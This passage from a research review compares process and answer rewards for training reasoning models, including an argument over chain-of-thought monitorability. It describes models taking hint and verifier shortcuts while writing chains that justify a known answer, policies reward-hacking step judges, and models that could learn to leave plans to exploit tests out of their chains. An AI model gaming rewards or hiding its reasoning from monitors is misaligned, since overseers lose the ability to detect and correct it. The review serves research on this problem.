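After each step of a chain, the method forces the model to start its answer and looks at the probabilities of the next token. If token *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the model's confidence is

$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Confidence is 0 when one token has all the probability and −2.08 (using natural logarithms) when eight tokens share it equally. The final score is the area under the curve of confidence over the reasoning chain, and a high score means that the model settled on an answer early. The calculation requires neither the correct answer nor the model's own statements about its confidence, which proved unreliable.

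The table gives F1 scores for detecting shortcuts taken by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. TRACE, an earlier method, samples eight answers at each cut and took at least ten times as long.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reads the chain | TRACE | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, faulty verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
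| Code, stated hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty verifier | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

If half the chains were shortcuts, a detector that flagged every chain would score 0.67. By that standard, reading the chain did not help, and no method worked on stated hints in code. However, GPT-4o, which read the chains, is an old model, and a stronger one might notice more. The confidence score uses only the first token of the answer, which carries little information if, for example, every answer opens with the same bracket.

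A capable model may be confident early because the question is easy, rather than because it took a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult mathematics problems, which makes this explanation less likely in their tests. In ordinary use, the method would need a way to tell an easy question from a leaked answer.

The researchers also tested whether two leading reward models could detect shortcuts. Among the mathematics responses they accepted, the share with correct answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that had not relied on a hint. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a chain written to justify a known answer often reads more smoothly than real working. Training with such a reward model could therefore encourage shortcuts. When the researchers attached a warning to each chain their method had flagged, the reward models accepted fewer shortcuts without becoming less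 accurate.

### The argument over rewarding the chain

These measures could all become rewards, as could the rubrics and step judges of earlier sections, but some researchers think developers should be wary of rewarding the chain at all. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which has 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They want developers to still be able to read a model's chain for signs that it intends to misbehave.

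Under a pure outcome reward, they argue, the chain affects the reward only by helping the model reach a good answer. A model that plans to exploit a flaw in a test gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its chain. If the reward also depends on whether the chain is short, valid, well written or inoffensive, the model can increase its reward by changing what it writes without changing how it decides, and the chain may become a less faithful record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* similarly describes the chain as a private space where a model can think without punishment. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that including a judge of the chain in the reward helped when the training pressure was low. Korbak and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such training can make chains less faithful.

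One argument for rewarding reasoning is that an outcome reward doesn't guarantee a faithful chain either. On many of the puzzles that Yu and colleagues studied, models trained with an outcome reward wrote chains that had nothing to do with the answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that large-scale outcome training could make chains drift from readable language. They also accept that rewarding the process might make models reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made monitoring only slightly less effective, they write, developers might reasonably choose it.

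Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks where a model has to write out its reasoning and tasks where it only tends to. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. In that case, a reward for valid steps acts on the reasoning that produces the answer. If the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, the same reward can improve the text without changing the decision.

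The results from Yu and colleagues slightly favour rewarding the chain, because rewarding sufficiency, a property of the text, also made the answers depend more on the text. But their models were small, and the experiments gave them little incentive to conceal reasoning. An answer can also depend heavily on a chain that leaves out something important, such as a hint the model used, and neither measure is designed to detect the omission.

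What the reward penalises also matters. Penalising false calculations encourages a model to correct them, but penalising admissions of bad intentions encourages it to leave the admissions out. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, as Ding and colleagues found when their policy learned to omit any step it was unsure of.

A developer could grade only the solution that the model writes for the reader after its private chain. This removes the direct pressure on the chain, but Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters usually produce both texts, so training the solution to look good may also change the chain. Developers can also measure chains without rewarding them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for a chain's legibility and coverage that are easy to obtain by prompting any capable language model. Coverage is close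 to what Yu and colleagues call sufficiency.

### What developers have done

In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to Claude Opus 4.5's documentation saying that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic later disclosed a technical error that had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward during training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, estimates that a few hours of checking could have found it in those two earlier models.

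Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a similar mistake at OpenAI, which discovered that some of its graders had seen the chains of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grader's scores or on how easily the chains could be monitored, and concluded that the training was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood mostly agrees, but notes that these tests could miss a small, consistent pressure against something that models rarely write. It also thinks other influences on the chain, such as rewards for the final output, may matter more than these accidents.

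GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is evidence that avoiding direct rewards on the chain is not enough to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain. Yet Astra's chains reveal less about its behaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they are shorter and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain is "progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 warning, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

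In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models became less able to control what they wrote in their chains as they received more reinforcement learning. Astra's control instead increased during that training, and the company is still investigating why. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a chain. Its researchers expect chains to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. More tasks would then resemble the puzzles that the 3B model answered equally well without a chain, where an outcome reward gives a model no incentive to write down how it reached its answer.

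## The case for answer rewards alone, and how to read the comparisons

Answer rewards have produced very capable models, despite their shortcomings in improving the chain of reasoning. The best-documented case is still *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025. R1-Zero, rewarded only for correct answers and formatting, reached 86.7% on AIME 2024 with a majority vote over 16 attempts. It got no reward for checking a result or trying a second approach, yet it did both more often as training went on. The finished R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, solved 22%.

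The argument for using answer rewards alone elsewhere is that an answer check takes few resources, favours sound chains when answers are hard to guess, and is as accurate at the end of training as at the start. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) compares the options similarly, describing programmed rules as needing the fewest resources, checks against a known answer as the hardest to exploit, and PRMs as prone to rewarding length.

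### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek's researchers tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process. They still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but thought these benefits didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They added that their failure does not prove the method can't work.

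Later work supports all three points to some degree. Policies have raised their scores by both splitting and merging steps, which would be harder if a step had a fixed definition. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of judging steps. Its step scores for agents that repair software averaged 0.489 on tasks the agent solved and 0.482 on tasks it failed, so they were of very little use for predicting success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how policies exploited two PRMs. With a PRM trained on step labels, the policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. With one trained without step labels, exploitation took much longer to appear, but the policy eventually wrote a single step and stopped. When the researchers trained a third PRM on labels from the second, the policy packed its entire solution into one long step.

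But "inevitably" is too strong. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adding an answer reward on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse they saw with a PRM alone. DeepSeek itself later trained a proof writer against a learned verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, and kept retraining the verifier as the proofs improved. The effort needed to keep a judge accurate is now a better objection than the claim that nobody can do it.

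### Conditions behind the R1 result

Answer rewards work only if the model can already get some answers right. DeepSeek first tried them on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose responses grew longer and more repetitive with no meaningful improvement on AIME. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Size is not the only factor, though. Trained with the same method, Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version.

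For smaller models, imitating a stronger model's reasoning chains can work better than any reward. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after imitating solutions generated with R1. This advantage depends on having a good teacher. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) studies inferring the best explanation for a set of facts. In its tests, reinforcement learning without the process reward beat imitation of synthetic explanations on every held-out task for a 4-billion-parameter model and on 9 of 11 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

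DeepSeek's rewards for R1 also depended partly on the chain itself. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the researchers added a reward equal to the share of the chain's words that were in the target language. This made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered performance. R1's safety judge also scored the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness judge scored only the final summary, because the researchers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the model's reasoning.

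### What developers disclosed in 2026

More recent technical reports describe both answer checks and learned judges. The table covers *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) and *AgentOmnia* (2026).

| Report | Tasks with a checkable answer | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules or test cases | The policy itself acts as the judge, with rubrics |
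| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules for logic, instructions and code; a model checks science and mathematics answers | A judge model compares the response with a fixed reference |
| *Pistis Technical Report* | Exact match, or degree of overlap when the task is to locate something in an image or video | A strong judge model |
| *AgentOmnia* | Rules, with a judge model if the rule fails to run | A judge model with a rubric |

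*GLM-5* (2026) likewise describes a mix of rules, outcome reward models and generative judges for general tasks. Learned judges have therefore become common, but mostly for tasks without an answer key. Step 3.5 Flash uses a model to check mathematics answers, but its purpose is to recognise correct answers more reliably than a rule can. Over 450 training steps, it improved results by 2.0% on average.

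DeepSeek goes furthest with V4, training the policy to judge as well as to answer. It no longer trains a separate model to output a preference score, and it reports that the new method needs only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but a judge that shares the policy's parameters may overlook the same errors as the policy, just as NVIDIA's three versions of Nemotron all approved the same invalid proof.

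Beyond these statements, a reader has to infer what developers do. DeepSeek mentions no scores for the individual steps of a mathematical argument, but that is weak evidence that it used none. It describes the judge as evaluating "policy trajectories", which could mean the final response or the whole chain. It also mentions length penalties, so it did not train even the reasoning models on correctness alone. The Pistis developers do separate the quality of an agent's intermediate actions from its final result. None of this is evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have described efforts to keep graders away from private chains, which leaves open how they reward written proofs or an agent's actions.

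### One model, five rewards

Controlled comparisons provide evidence that these disclosures can't. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K's word problems with GRPO and changed only the reward. Their process reward is the share of intermediate calculations that match between the model's solution and the reference solution, with a penalty if the model's chain has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The outcome reward is the usual binary one, and the mixed rewards are weighted sums of the two, with weight λ on the process reward.

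The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and two measures from a sample of 45. A chain is valid if it has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Process weight λ | Accuracy | Valid chains | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 10 of 45 | 6.5 steps |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 27 of 45 | 3.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | Not given | Not given |
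| 0.1 | 49.3% | Not given | Not given |
| 0 | 53.8% | 18 of 45 | 3.6 steps |
| Untrained | 33.1% | 25 of 45 | 3.0 steps |

The process reward alone gave the highest accuracy, 10 points above the outcome reward, but the fewest valid chains. The paper's abstract claims more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but its own results contradict this. By GPT-4o's classification, the process-trained model often contradicted itself, and the researchers saw it duplicate steps or digress before returning to the right calculation. The reward scored the process by matching numbers, which did not produce a coherent argument. The mixture with λ = 0.9 produced much more coherent reasoning, although 45 questions and one training run are limited evidence.

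The accuracy gap may come from the extra information in the process reward rather than from scoring steps. The process reward uses the reference solution's intermediate results, while the outcome reward uses only its final number. The process reward also checks the outcome indirectly, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives the answer.

The result for λ = 0.1 is also odd, since adding a little process reward did worse than adding none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. The standard GRPO formula would also make the weight misleading. If all five rollouts in a group have wrong answers, they differ only in the process term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1, so the process term controls the update as fully as it would at λ = 1. The mixture would therefore depend less on outcomes than its weight implies, but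 that doesn't explain why it did worse than both pure rewards. Sampling error on the test questions is about 2 points for a difference between two models. Each version was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) similarly varied the process reward's weight on logic tasks. Training with no process reward made the model worse at abduction (inferring a likely cause from its effects), and a process weight of 0.2 was enough to undo this decline. This agrees with the idea that a small process term can help where answers alone mislead. However, the study's main comparisons count an attempt as successful only if its reasoning also passes a check, so rewarding a model for matching reference reasoning trains it directly for part of the test.

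Comparisons on larger models are rare. Ding and colleagues tested FAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, changing little besides the reward, and found modest gains in accuracy and fewer flawed chains. Qwen2.5-32B is still far smaller than the 671-billion-parameter model behind R1. Comparisons on small models may also overstate the benefit of process rewards, since answer rewards most often provide no signal for small models.

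### One number for two improvements

Palandye and colleagues define CoT-Pass@1 as whether the chain leads to a correct answer, so it equals ordinary accuracy. Wen and colleagues use the same name for a measure that also requires the chain itself to be correct. A reader who missed the difference would take the process reward's score of 0.64 as evidence of sound reasoning, even though 10 of the model's 45 chains were valid.

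Even the stricter measure can mislead, because it combines accuracy with the share of correct answers that have sound chains. A model that answers 60% of problems correctly, with sound chains for 70% of those answers, scores 42%. Training could raise that score to about 54% by increasing the sound share to 90% with accuracy unchanged, or by increasing accuracy to 77% with the sound share unchanged. Only the first change improves the reasoning behind correct answers. Reporting accuracy and the sound share separately would show which change occurred.

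The choice of judge matters as much as the measure. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics, trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 medical prompts, changing only the source of the rubrics, and tested them on 500 other prompts with rubrics written by experts. The design is careful except that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the responses in both training and testing. If Gemini overrates a certain style, a model can learn that style in training and get inflated scores in the test. Both versions trained with this judge, so some of the bias should cancel when they are compared, but only if both learned to exploit it equally well. Expert rubrics do not remove the problem, because Gemini still decides whether a response meets them.

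### When random rewards work

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewards for format alone and even for incorrect answers also raised Qwen's scores.

Random rewards should have no effect on average, since every chain has an expected advantage of zero. One explanation is the limit that GRPO places on each change. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. For each token, GRPO maximises

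$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once ρ is above the upper limit, only a negative advantage still changes the token's probability, and once it is below the lower limit, only a positive one does. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that started at 0.9. It would pass the upper limit at 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever applies, and there the only remaining push is upwards. A token that started at 0.1 can pass both limits, at 0.08 and 0.12, so the two effects can offset each other. Random rewards may thus make the model's existing habits stronger. Qwen2.5-Math's habits include reasoning in the form of computer code, which seems to help it on this benchmark.

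Gupta and Joshi compare this explanation with two others. The first is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH-500 problems from their openings, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8% of the problems, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* similarly argues that the training leads Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The second explanation is that stronger models benefit more, whatever their family, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It adds that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, so almost any training will look effective if a poor prompt lowers the baseline.

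*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) suggests that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen. The researchers gave random rewards to OLMo-2, an open model that had gained little or nothing in earlier tests. Two versions trained on the same rollouts and random rewards changed by different amounts. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, accuracy after 500 training steps differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. They conclude that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that some random updates then reinforce.

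It isn't settled which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. Whichever is right, comparisons of rewards should include a random reward and use test problems newer than the model. R1's result on AIME 2025 meets the second condition, which is one reason it remains stronger evidence for answer rewards than most gains on MATH-500.

### The cost of judging

Comparisons usually use the same number of rollouts for each reward but don't account for the time it takes to score them. In the studies described earlier, the added training time ranged from about 3% for the programmed chess checks to about 25% for ratings from a language model.

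*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains why the compute needed for scoring depends on the type of judge. A model that gives one score to a finished response reads it once, which takes much less compute than writing it. Scoring the process may take several passes or a search. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pass for every step and acknowledges that its training could take substantially more compute than training on answers. Its gains hold for equal numbers of rollouts, not for equal compute. A PRM that reads from left to right can in principle score every step in one pass, so some of the extra compute depends on the software.

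Rubrics can take even more compute. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini judged every criterion for eight responses to each prompt, so a rubric with ten criteria required 80 judgments per prompt. The training itself used another 64 high-end H200 chips. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion parameters for each token, while the model learning to write the rubrics used 3 billion. *AgentOmnia* names this kind of judging as a main bottleneck in large-scale training.

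The generative judge in the TIPS experiments produced about 1,800 tokens per solution. At that rate, judging R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have taken roughly 9.6 billion tokens. R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens of reasoning on competition problems. If R1-Zero's attempts were that long, the judge would have added about a fifth to the text that the system had to generate, not counting the computation needed to read the attempts. That is feasible, but a developer could use the same computation to generate more attempts instead.

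The baseline should therefore get the same compute budget. If judging adds 25%, the answer-only version should get ten rollouts per group instead of eight. Jung and colleagues ran a control like this for ProVer and found that extra rollouts did not help GRPO, which makes ProVer's gain more convincing. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) sets out a more systematic design, with 108 runs covering every combination of three fixed compute levels, nine sizes for the trainable part of the model and four kinds of reward, plus 27 runs that use a dedicated PRM.

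### A fair test

A researcher could test whether a process reward makes reasoning sounder by training several versions of one model with different rewards, using the same problems and spending the same effort on tuning each version. These controls would separate the effect of the reward from other possible causes.

| Version | What a comparison with it tests |
|---|---|
| Answer reward, with extra rollouts worth the cost of judging | Whether the judge is a better use of computation |
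| Answer reward, after first imitating any reference solutions the process reward uses | Whether the gain comes from extra information |
| Random reward | Whether any training at all would have raised the score |
| Answer and process rewards together | Whether the process reward adds anything to the answer check |
| Process reward alone | Whether the policy exploits the judge when no answer check restrains it |

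The researcher would report accuracy separately from the share of correct answers with sound chains. Soundness should be judged by people who don't know which version wrote each chain, by a formal checker, or by a model from another family that played no part in training. The researcher should compare chains on problems that both versions solved, because a version that solves harder problems has more opportunities for flawed reasoning. The sample also needs to be large enough to detect a difference. Human reviewers checked 60 correct answers from FAPO and 60 from its baseline, and found flaws in 15% of FAPO's and 25% of the baseline's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, they would have needed about 250 from each.

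Testing at least two model families, running each version several times, and using problems written after the models' training data ended would guard against results that depend on quirks of Qwen or a lucky run. The researcher should also decide in advance when to measure, and let training continue well past that point, because Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only runs looked good at their best checkpoints but collapsed later.
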